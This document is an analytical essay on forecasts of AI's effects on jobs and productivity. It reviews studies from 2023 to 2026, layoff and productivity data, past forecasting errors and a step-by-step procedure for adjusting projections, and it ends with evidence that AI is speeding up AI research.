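Newer models have made the first three of Acemoglu's inputs outdated. The task ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The 23 percent comes from a study of image recognition, which typically required a firm to pay for a custom system for each task. Language models need much less customization because one subscription covers many tasks.

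Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks after ten years, and a survey of American workers suggests that this estimate is already out of date. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 35 and 40 percent of workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, and that the median user did so for five hours a week. That comes to roughly 5 percent of all working hours. The comparison is loose, because an hour spent using AI is not the same as a task done at lower cost, but adoption in the third year was already near the level Acemoglu expected in the tenth.

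Acemoglu's 27 percent saving is the average of a 40 percent saving in writing tasks with ChatGPT and a 14 percent gain at a call center where software suggested replies. Current models can complete whole programming tasks on their own. In 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimated that Claude cut the time a task took by 80 percent on average. Using a calculation similar to Acemoglu's, they estimated that this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. Their estimate is probably too high, because Claude estimated how long the tasks would have taken without it and they left out the time people spend checking its work.

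Doubling all three outdated inputs would multiply Acemoglu's total by eight, to 5.3 percent. That corresponds to nearly 1 percentage point of labor productivity growth a year, still less than Goldman Sachs expected. His method also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years.

Aggregate statistics can't confirm Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year, though a productivity boom could disprove it. By the rule used earlier for detecting a change in trend, an effect that small would take about two thousand years to stand out from normal variation, while an effect of 1.5 points a year would take four.

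### Unemployment and layoffs at the end of 2026

Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that American unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026. The rate has been below 5 percent since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so May 2026, the earliest date in Amodei's range, passed without unemployment near the level he warned of.

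Unemployment would have to rise 6 points in three and a half years to reach 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range, by May 2030. It has risen that fast before, but only in a severe downturn; it rose 5 points in the recession of 2007–09. In their March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs would raise national unemployment from 4 to 13 percent. Reaching 10 percent would therefore require about two-thirds of those workers to lose their jobs and find no others.

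The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November. If that 1 million were all counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6 percent.

Hiring is much weaker than you would expect from the unemployment rate. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 86,000. Over the whole year, they added an average of 71,000 a month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that even slower job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is close to zero and there are few new workers to hire.

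Another explanation is that employers need fewer people. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the jump in productivity could account for slow job growth in a growing economy. Falling unemployment fits a shortage of workers better than a shortage of jobs. But wages rose only 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and if workers were scarce, employers should have had to pay more. The national totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

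Employers increasingly cite AI as the reason for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 75,321 layoffs announced in November, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Companies cited AI for 28 percent of them. Consumer goods makers and insurers now give this reason, as well as technology companies.

Between January and November, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). These made up 21 percent of all announced cuts and were 160 percent more than a year earlier. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41 percent over the same period.

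These counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. The November figure for AI was more than 16 times October's, which reflects a few large announcements rather than a sudden change in technology. Some announced cuts will take years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to use automation to reduce its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but the counts leave out employers who stop hiring without announcing it. Even if AI caused all 20,992 cuts attributed to it in November, they would equal only about 1 percent of the layoffs and dismissals in a normal month.

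### Do exposed jobs shrink?

Most studies of AI and jobs rely on exposure scores. In the best-known scoring system, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could let a worker do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally important tasks rated 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an overall score of 0.5. Another index, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, matches AI's abilities to the abilities each occupation requires.

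In 2026 the labor economist Gad Levanon compared both scores with federal data on employment by occupation. Some occupations shrink only because their industry is shrinking, so he measured each one's growth relative to the average growth of the industries that employ it. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations between 2023 and 2025, the correlation between exposure and this relative growth was +0.28 for the Felten index and +0.05 for the Eloundou score. A negative correlation would be expected if exposure led to job losses.

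Levanon concludes that the scores fail to measure the risk of displacement, but his evidence does not fully support this. With only 29 groups, chance could plausibly explain any correlation between about −0.37 and 0.37. The true correlation for the Eloundou score could be as low as −0.3. Still, neither score has been shown to identify shrinking occupations, whereas the older ratings by Frey and Osborne had at least a weak correlation in the expected direction between 2013 and 2018.

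The individual occupations are more informative. The table gives yearly growth relative to each occupation's industries.

| Occupation | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
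| Operations specialties managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |

Clerical work declined, while management, engineering and law kept growing, although the Felten index rates managers and lawyers among the most exposed to AI. Levanon thinks the difference depends on how fully someone can specify a job's output in advance and check it afterward. If software takes over a record clerk's routine tasks, little of the job is left, but a manager who loses the same share of tasks still has to make decisions and answer for them. He finds the same split within computing, where programmers who write code to someone else's design are losing jobs, while employment of software developers, who design the programs, grew about 2 percent a year.

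His explanation fits the data partly because he devised it after seeing them. He admits this about secretaries, whose recovery he explains by supposing that earlier computers had already taken over their routine tasks. The pattern also resembles the one Coelli and Borland found for 2013–18, when office and sales jobs did worst. Translators are better evidence for a new effect. Their number grew by almost half between 2008 and 2018, even though translation software already existed, and is now falling. However, the federal data omit freelancers and may exaggerate the fall.

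Levanon expects employment of claims adjusters, benefits specialists and cost estimators, which is still steady or growing, to start declining within two to three years. If it does, he will have used his measure to identify declines before they appeared in the data, which few earlier forecasters managed to do.

The decline in clerical jobs may have causes other than generative AI. One reader of the article argued that companies had hired too many customer service and office staff between 2020 and 2022 and would have cut back anyway. Levanon acknowledges that he can't separate the effects of generative AI from those of other technology or of a general slowdown in office hiring at the same time. His data also contain little from 2025 and nothing from 2026, so they barely cover the period when the newest models were available.

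Frey and Osborne forecast in 2023 that call center operators would vanish, but the occupation is on course to shrink rather than disappear. At a decline of 4.2 percent a year, the number of customer service representatives would halve in about 16 years.

### Workers in their early twenties

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides the most influential evidence of harm. They used records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers, to compare age groups within occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 6 to 16 percent after late 2022, depending on the comparison. Employment did not fall similarly among older workers in the same occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

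Comparing age groups within an occupation rules out some other explanations. If demand for software had collapsed, experienced programmers should have lost jobs too. But an employer that overhired in 2021 and wants to shrink often stops hiring before it lays anyone off, which also hurts young workers most. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so the timing fits either AI or a hiring slowdown as the cause.

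Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same effect in the government's monthly household survey. Their exposure score is based on actual use of Claude and is much lower than theoretical exposure. For example, nobody in the data used Claude to authorize drug refills, though it could speed up the task. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but use of Claude covered 33 percent.

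One study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The study's test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have revealed a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent, but it could have missed effects smaller than about 1 point.

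In the study, about 2 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for exposed occupations fell by 14 percent compared with 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25. Young people who were not hired into exposed occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or returned to school.

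Amodei warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. A 16 percent loss would be about a third of that, if AI caused it and if workers aged 22 to 25 are a fair proxy for entry-level workers. His forecast for young workers therefore looks much closer to coming true than his forecast for unemployment, although the payroll study mainly covers the years before he made these forecasts.

### Why the studies disagree

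Hartley and colleagues tested whether job postings and layoffs changed more in exposed occupations after November 2022. They found no statistically significant effect on either when they measured exposure with the Eloundou score, but a sharp fall in postings when they used Anthropic's score.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) found no link between exposure to AI and jobs gained or lost at individual workplaces, based on records up to early 2026.

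| Study | Exposure based on | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Occupations' exposure to AI | Employment, ages 22–25 | Down 6–16% |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Actual use of Claude | Unemployment, all ages | No clear change |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Actual use of Claude | New hires, ages 22–25 | Down 14% |
| Hartley and colleagues | Tasks AI could speed up | Job postings | No clear change |
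| Hartley and colleagues | Actual use of Claude | Job postings | Down 11% per 10 points of adoption |
| Esposito and Zhang | Language-model exposure | Jobs gained and lost | No link |

Some of these results are compatible, because a serious problem for young people can leave an occupation's unemployment rate unchanged. If an exposed occupation has 1,000 workers, 80 of them under 26, a 16 percent fall in employment among the young would eliminate about 13 jobs, or 1.3 percent of the total. The household survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it doesn't count graduates who never got a first job as unemployed members of that occupation.

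The choice of exposure score explains another part of the disagreement. Scores based on actual use may be the better guide, because they leave out tasks that AI could do but isn't doing. But Hartley and colleagues distrust them because firms that are already short of money may adopt AI to save on labor, in which case weak hiring leads to AI use, not the reverse. Scores based only on what AI could do avoid that problem, but if Levanon is right that they rank the wrong jobs as vulnerable, a study that uses them will miss real losses.

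Hartley and colleagues find no significant effect, but while their results rule out a collapse in employment, they don't rule out losses that the affected workers would consider serious. They estimate that job postings are 2.7 percent lower when predicted AI use is 10 percentage points higher, but the fall could be as large as 8 percent. The monthly rate at which workers become unemployed could be up to 0.37 percentage points higher, an increase of about a third on a base of about 1.1 percent. Their data on postings end in February 2025.

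Some effects may take time to appear. Esposito and Zhang studied the spread of computers between 1982 and 1998. New firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost 1 million. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 employed 42 percent of workers. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts hours of paid work by 4.6 percent. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and then recover.

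This model predicts the lack of a link in their data, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. The data therefore do not support their model over the simpler explanation. Other studies they cite find that people are starting 10 to 20 percent more businesses in industries where AI helps founders. If those firms go on to hire, early studies of existing employers will have overstated the net loss of jobs.

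### Productivity and the bet

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose while hours worked did not change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figure on December 8 in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A month earlier, it had estimated 3.6 percent.

Quarterly rates are volatile, and an annual rate of 4.9 percent means productivity rose only about 1.2 percent in the quarter. Growth over the whole year is a better guide, and it was 2.4 percent, revised from the 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent over the year, so the gains came from other sectors.

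For the bet, the relevant number is the average since the end of 2019, which is 2.3 percent a year. Brynjolfsson needs 1.8 percent over ten years. After six and three-quarter years at 2.3 percent, he wins if productivity grows faster than about 0.8 percent a year until the end of 2029:

total needed: 1.018^10 = 1.195

achieved so far: 1.023^6.75 = 1.166

still needed: 1.195 ÷ 1.166 = 1.025, or 0.8% a year for 3.25 years

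Productivity grew 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Even if growth returned to that rate, Gordon would have only about a one-in-five chance of winning, given normal variation. If the recent trend continues, his chance is much smaller.

Brynjolfsson's lead is weak evidence for his views on AI, because part of the productivity gain came before ChatGPT. The threshold was also below the 2.2 percent average since 1947, so a forecaster who ignored technology and expected growth to return to that average would have taken the same side. Gordon could win only if the slow growth after 2007 continued.

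### Labor productivity and TFP give different signals

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published by the San Francisco Fed in May 2026, examines whether the recent gains will last. It assumes that the economy alternates between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that it is now in a high one. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57 percent based on labor productivity but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity.

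The likely reason is heavy spending on data centers, chips and software, since extra equipment raises labor productivity but not TFP. The official figures for 2025 are consistent with this explanation. Labor productivity grew slightly faster than its average since 1987, and TFP grew slightly slower than its own average.

Goldman Sachs predicted labor productivity and Acemoglu predicted total factor productivity, so a boom in data center construction could bring the economy closer to Goldman Sachs's forecast without contradicting Acemoglu's. The gain in labor productivity could also end when the investment does, as the computer boom's contribution shrank once firms bought less equipment.

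The San Francisco Fed finds some reason for optimism in the 1990s. Labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP around mid-1996, and fast growth followed. When the Fed's economists ran their model on data only up to 1997, it gave rising but uncertain probabilities, much like today's. Forecasters recognized that surge late, and hidden investment of the kind the J-curve describes could again be holding down measured TFP.

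But the 1990s are a single case, chosen because a surge followed. The comparison would be stronger if the economists had counted how often labor productivity outpaced TFP without a surge following. They also estimated their probabilities before the strong third quarter of 2026, which should raise the first probability. Whether it raises the second depends on how much of the growth came from new equipment.

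### What workers and executives expect

Hartley and colleagues asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. In March 2026, when they first asked all respondents, the average answer was 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among others.

The average of 20 percent doesn't represent the typical worker, because roughly half of the respondents put the chance below 5 percent. The rest must have averaged nearly 40 percent. In an earlier New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within one year at 13 percent, or about 24 percent over two years. Workers who say 20 percent for AI alone therefore expect either far more job loss than usual or almost none from other causes.

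If the workers' forecast of 20 percent were accurate, about 32 million Americans would lose their jobs to AI by March 2028, or 1.3 million a month. Companies have announced about 13,000 job cuts a month that they attribute to AI. Those announcements leave out many job losses, but they would have to leave out 99 of every 100 for the forecast to be on track.

People who use AI more are more afraid of it, even within the same broad occupation. Using it ten more hours a week is associated with fear that is 3.2 points higher. Those who use it for programming or technical design worry more than those who use it for writing. They may be seeing early what AI can do, but they learn little from using it about whether their employer will sell more when its costs fall. Hinton lacked similar knowledge when he advised against training radiologists.

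Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80 percent said that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent.

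The forecast gain of 1.4 percent in three years is slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate implies for ten years, and less than a third of what Goldman Sachs's rate would produce in three. Executives in the World Economic Forum's surveys repeatedly overestimated how fast they would automate, so this forecast may be too high. Like those surveys, the forecast leaves out jobs at companies that don't exist yet. When Yotzov and colleagues asked employees instead of executives, the employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

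## Errors that recur and how to adjust current AI projections

Executives who forecast the effects of AI may be repeating much older mistakes. The table compares fourteen forecasts that are specific enough to score. Most are famous, so nobody can infer a general failure rate from them, but the causes of their errors recur.

| Forecast | Type of claim | Direction of error | Rough size | Main cause |
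|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930: a 15-hour week by 2030 | Hours | Too bold so far | US week down 8.5 hours by 2012, against 32 | Expected people to take higher incomes as leisure |
| Simon, about 1960: machines able to do any work by about 1985 | Capability | Too bold | Decades | Assumed progress on some tasks would extend to all |
| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964: almost no new private jobs | Net jobs | Too bold | About 7 million or more added by 1975 | Blamed machines for weak demand |
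| Leontief and Duchin, 1986: clerical share of jobs down 6.4 points by 2000 | Occupation | Too bold | Down 2.2 points | Optimistic savings, no scale effect |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1988–2000: typists down 6% | Occupation | Too cautious | Down 51% | Small adjustments for new technology |
| Professional forecasters, 1997: growth of 1.4% a year | Productivity | Too cautious | 1.5 points a year | Extended the recent trend |
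| Professional forecasters, 2006: growth of 2.4% a year | Productivity | Too bold | 1 point a year | Extended the recent trend |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: computers can't turn left in traffic | Capability | Too cautious | Self-driving cars on public roads in about six years | Underrated learning from examples |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013, as popularly read: 47% of jobs gone in a decade or two | Jobs | Too bold so far | High-risk jobs up about 7% by 2018 | Treated feasibility as adoption |
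| Forrester, 2015: 1 million US sales jobs lost by 2020 | Jobs | Too bold | 158,000 more than in 2012 | Overlooked growing demand for services |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Occupation | Too bold | Number of radiologists up about 10% | Took one task for the whole job |
| World Economic Forum, 2018: machines' share of work up 13 points in four years | Adoption | Too bold | Up about 5 points | Took firms' plans for outcomes |
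| Office for Budget Responsibility, March 2025: UK growth returning to 1.25% a year | Productivity | Probably too bold | Cut to 0.7–1.0% within a year | Expected a return to the old trend |
| Acemoglu, 2024: AI affects 4.6% of tasks by 2034 | Adoption | Probably too cautious | AI in use for about 5% of working hours by late 2025 | Relied on data from early 2023 |

No forecast of a large net job loss has come true by its deadline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually underestimated how much the mix of occupations would change, though a forecaster with limited knowledge should stay fairly close to the average. Productivity forecasters were too pessimistic just before the surge of the late 1990s and too optimistic just before it ended.

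In three of the bold forecasts, the actual change was roughly a third of what the forecaster expected. It was 27 percent of the expected change for Keynes's working week, 34 percent for Leontief and Duchin's clerical share and 38 percent for the World Economic Forum's machines. Dividing every alarming forecast by three is still a bad rule, because it would have worsened the projection for typists, which was already about eight times too small.

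### Why the same errors return

Even an enormous productivity gain doesn't guarantee fast adoption, though forecasters who see a machine work tend to assume that buyers will soon want it. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) describes slow adoption on farms. Steam-powered machines existed in the early 1800s, but farmers began threshing grain with steam engines only in the 1860s. The engines raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, yet adoption took roughly another fifty years. Electric lighting had reached only 3 percent of American homes by 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb.

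Employment can fall quickly once customers stop wanting the product. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of photographic process workers, who develop and print film, fell by half. That is 13 percent a year, which is very fast by historical standards, although a forecaster quoted by Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, cites these workers as evidence that jobs outlast the need for them.

The scale effect also differs between industries. Deming and colleagues point out that people need only so much food, so as farmers became more productive, families spent a smaller share of their income on food and farms employed fewer people. Richer people want more education and healthcare, so greater productivity is less likely to reduce employment in those industries. A forecast will therefore overstate job losses in hospitals if it assumes fixed demand, and understate them on farms if it assumes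 growing demand.

New work is harder to predict because nobody can survey an occupation before it exists. Deming and colleagues summarize research that linked patents to new job titles in the US census after 1940. Some inventions replaced workers, and others created new tasks for them. From 1940 to 1980, production workers were heavily exposed to inventions that replaced labor, while clerks were heavily exposed to ones that created work. Clerical employment later shrank, so a group that gains from one generation of machines can lose from the next.

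Rating an occupation as a whole hides which of its tasks a machine affects. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, had a language model describe the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely the descriptions resembled the text of patents from the same period. Occupations whose tasks resembled the patents more on average had slower employment growth. At the same average, occupations did better if the resemblance was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could shift their effort to the others. Software that files an economist's expense reports, for example, leaves more time for research, whereas automatic switching took over nearly everything a telephone operator did. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore have opposite prospects.

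Extending a recent trend works better for forecasting employment in an occupation than for forecasting productivity, where yearly noise can hide a change in the trend for a decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrongly expected established declines in occupations to slow, while the professional forecasters assumed that fast productivity growth would last.

A forecast can have a deadline and still be imprecise. Overcoming Bias' *Automation* quotes the moderator of a 2019 debate between Democratic presidential candidates, who said that "about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation" within ten years. The deadline is 2029, but the word "could" leaves open whether anyone expected the loss, and it's unclear from the quote whether to subtract new jobs.

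### How fast work has changed since 1880

Deming and colleagues measured the speed of change with an index they call churn. They sorted American workers into about 20 occupational groups, calculated how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, and added up the changes, counting rises and falls alike. For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which added 1.7 points to the index.

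The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farming was still shrinking, clerical work was growing fast, and transportation fell from 15 to 8 percent of employment as cars replaced railroads. Much of the alarm about automation in the 2010s, including the 47 percent estimate, came during the most stable period in almost 150 years, 1990 to 2017.

| Group | Period | Fall in share of employment per decade |
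|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1880–1980 | 20–25% |
| Blue-collar production | Since 1970 | 20% |
| Office and administrative support | 2002–12 | 12% |
| Office and administrative support | 2012–22 | 22% |
| Retail sales | 2013–23 | 25% |

Even in these large and famous declines, a group lost at most about a quarter of its share in ten years, or a little under 3 percent a year. Single occupations can shrink much faster, though Handel found that large ones rarely do. If half of entry-level office jobs disappeared in five years, the slowest pace in Amodei's warning, their number would fall by 13 percent a year. The number of photographic process workers fell that fast, but no large group of occupations has shrunk at that rate.

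The index covers all causes of change, including immigration and the entry of women into paid work, so it overstates the effect of technology. But it also misses movement between jobs within the same broad group. Deming and colleagues found that change sped up after the pandemic, but they can't yet tell whether the faster pace will last.

Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, examined whether automation had departed from past patterns, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. They found no significant rise in average automation. Pay, employment and two published ratings of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 percent of the differences in automation between jobs. Twenty-five ordinary job features, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work, explained about 55 percent, and adding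 the ratings to these features explained little more. The features that best predicted automation did not change over the twenty years.

Increases in automation also did not predict changes in a job's pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers have "little to fear" even if an automation revolution comes. That goes too far, because data from a period without a revolution can't show what would happen during one. They also acknowledge that the experts' standards may have changed. If a rater in 2019 expected more of a "highly automated" job than a rater in 1999 did, the ratings could stay flat while automation increased.

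Patent data give another reason to be cautious about projecting past patterns forward. Schmidt and colleagues found that inventions affecting manual tasks consistently reduced employment. Inventions affecting cognitive tasks were associated with rising employment before computers spread and with falling employment after the 1960s. Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to reverse a century-long pattern by favoring occupations with less education, lower pay and more men. The evidence so far is mixed. In Levanon's data for 2023–25, clerical jobs declined while jobs for lawyers and managers, who are better educated and better paid, increased.

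### A procedure for adjusting a projection

These errors suggest a way to adjust a projection about AI:

1. Restate the claim as a quantity with a date and a place. For jobs, say whether the loss is gross or net.
2. Start from a base rate. For an occupation, this is its growth over the past ten years. For productivity, it is a long average or the effect of an earlier technology.
3. Estimate four things separately: how much work AI can do, how much of that it can do at a profit, how many of those uses firms will have adopted by the date, and how much labor each use saves.
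4. If the claim is about jobs, estimate how much more customers will buy when the price falls, and who will do the extra work.
5. Widen the range to match past errors. Give any scenario that breaks the historical pattern its own probability.

The third step uses a simple product:

labor saved = feasible share × profitable share × adopted share × time saved

If output stays the same, this is the fraction of working hours that employers no longer need. If all those hours go into producing more, output per hour and total output both rise by:

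1 ÷ (1 − labor saved) − 1

The formula leaves out new products and faster research, and it assumes that capital grows in step with output.

### The Goldman Sachs estimate, step by step

Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the ten years after wide adoption. More than a third of American workers used generative AI at work by late 2025, so the end of that year is a reasonable starting point. Counting from then, the forecast is that US output per hour at the end of 2035 will be about 16 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

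Computers and related equipment, the last comparable technology, provide the base rate. They added about 0.7 points to annual growth in the late 1990s, and the surge lasted about ten years. A boost from AI of the same size and length would raise output per hour by a little over 7 percent, less than half of what Goldman Sachs expected.

The next table splits the effect into factors. The last column shows how much growth AI adds per year when one factor is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

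| Factor, for 2035 | Low | Middle | High | Added growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do | 20% | 50% | 70% | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Share of it that is profitable | 23% | 50% | 80% | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Share of profitable uses adopted | 40% | 60% | 90% | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Time saved on each use | 27% | 40% | 80% | 0.4 to 1.3 |

The low values for feasibility, profitability and time saved are Acemoglu's inputs, which newer models have surpassed. The middle value for feasibility is slightly above the share of jobs that are professional, which Deming and colleagues put at about 45 percent. The range for adoption roughly follows McKinsey's estimates of how fast technologies spread. The high value for time saved is Anthropic's estimate, which is probably too high. The remaining values are judgments that readers with better evidence should change.

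Multiplying the middle values gives 6 percent of labor saved:

50% × 50% × 60% × 40% = 6%

Output per hour then rises 6.4 percent in ten years, or 0.6 points a year, close to the base rate from computers.

Changing the estimate of time saved from low to high moves the result by 0.9 points, more than any other factor does. These estimates also go out of date quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers new data on software developers in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down, but newer ones appear to speed them up. A forecaster who relied on the earlier experiment would have been wrong about the direction of the effect within about a year.

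If the four errors are independent, they combine the same way as the errors in productivity forecasts, and the range for AI's contribution is about 0 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs's estimate is at the top of this range, so it is possible but shouldn't be the central forecast.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, half a point faster than the usual medium-run forecasts of 2.0 percent. That is close to the middle estimate here, but the comparison is rough because the survey asked about total output.

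A forecast of productivity growth needs a wider range than a forecast of AI's contribution to it. Adding 0.6 points for AI to the 1.5 percent growth of 2007–19 gives 2.1 percent a year. Including the typical ten-year forecast error of 0.8 points gives a range of about 1.1 to 3.3 percent, which would make output per hour between 12 and 38 percent higher in 2035 than in 2025. The latest year's growth of 2.4 percent is within this range, but the range is wide enough to include most plausible figures.

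### Forecasts that anyone can check

Some forecasters already follow part of this procedure. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* publishes pooled predictions about American employment that change as news arrives. According to Metaculus, the tournament behind it has 93 questions on subjects such as employment in particular occupations, wages and AI adoption, with deadlines in 2030 and 2035. Forecasters give ranges as well as single numbers, so evaluators can later test their calibration as well as measure their errors.

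In the first round, the forecasters expected total employment to fall about 3 percent by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3 percent. They expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink 17.2 percent and the least exposed to grow 4.6 percent.

The forecast decline in exposed occupations has precedents. If total employment falls 3 percent, their share of jobs would shrink by about 15 percent, less than office workers' share shrank between 2012 and 2022. The forecast for total employment is more unusual, because employment grew 6.6 percent from 2008 to 2018 and 12.9 percent from 2014 to 2024.

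The boldest forecast, reported by Metaculus, is an expected fall in the working week from 38 to 34 hours, nearly twice the average pace per decade between 1830 and 1930. Together, fewer jobs and shorter weeks would cut total hours by 13 percent. Most of that cut would come from shorter weeks, as Keynes expected, although the country's working week has barely changed since 1970. Forecasters also mention "dark leisure", in which people stay at work but do less. If that happens, official figures could overstate the hours people really work, making the forecast harder to score.

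Pooling forecasts does not remove disagreement. One forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, expects employment to be about 11 percent lower by 2035, counting people who give up looking for work. Another, in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, points out that eliminating 7 million warehouse laborer and mover jobs would take "a lot of robots". At one robot per job, that is 700,000 robots a year for ten years for this group of workers alone.

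The typical question has only 27 active forecasters, according to Metaculus, and none of the long-range questions has come due. The pooled forecasts are a good example of checkable claims, but they don't yet have a record to show that they are more accurate than a simple trend.

### If AI also does the new work

The strongest objection to this procedure is that its base rates come from machines that could do only some kinds of work. People who left farms could work in factories, and people who left factories could work in offices. If AI can do nearly every task better and more cheaply than people, it can also do the extra work that lower prices create and the work in new occupations. The offset that Schmidt and colleagues found would disappear too, because it requires unaffected tasks that workers can move to.

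AI may also speed up its own development. If it does, it could improve faster than any earlier technology did, and a forecast based on this year's models could be out of date before anyone can test it.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. By its measure, the company made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

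Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

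Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her simple model, researchers need both labor and computing power for experiments, and the two matter equally:

pace of discovery = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

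If computing power stays the same, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labor. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so the pace of algorithmic improvement must more than double to double the overall pace. Each discovery also makes the next one harder. Cotra concludes that AI may now multiply researchers' effective labor by about ten, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

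This is also evidence for the scale effect. Cotra assumes that the human research workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. If so, a roughly tenfold increase in effective labor has not yet reduced the number of human researchers, because the company wants far more research than it can get. Few employers want that much more output. For example, an insurer whose clerks became ten times as productive would not process ten times as many claims.

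The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. They estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods to reach these dates, and most of their simple extrapolations point to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

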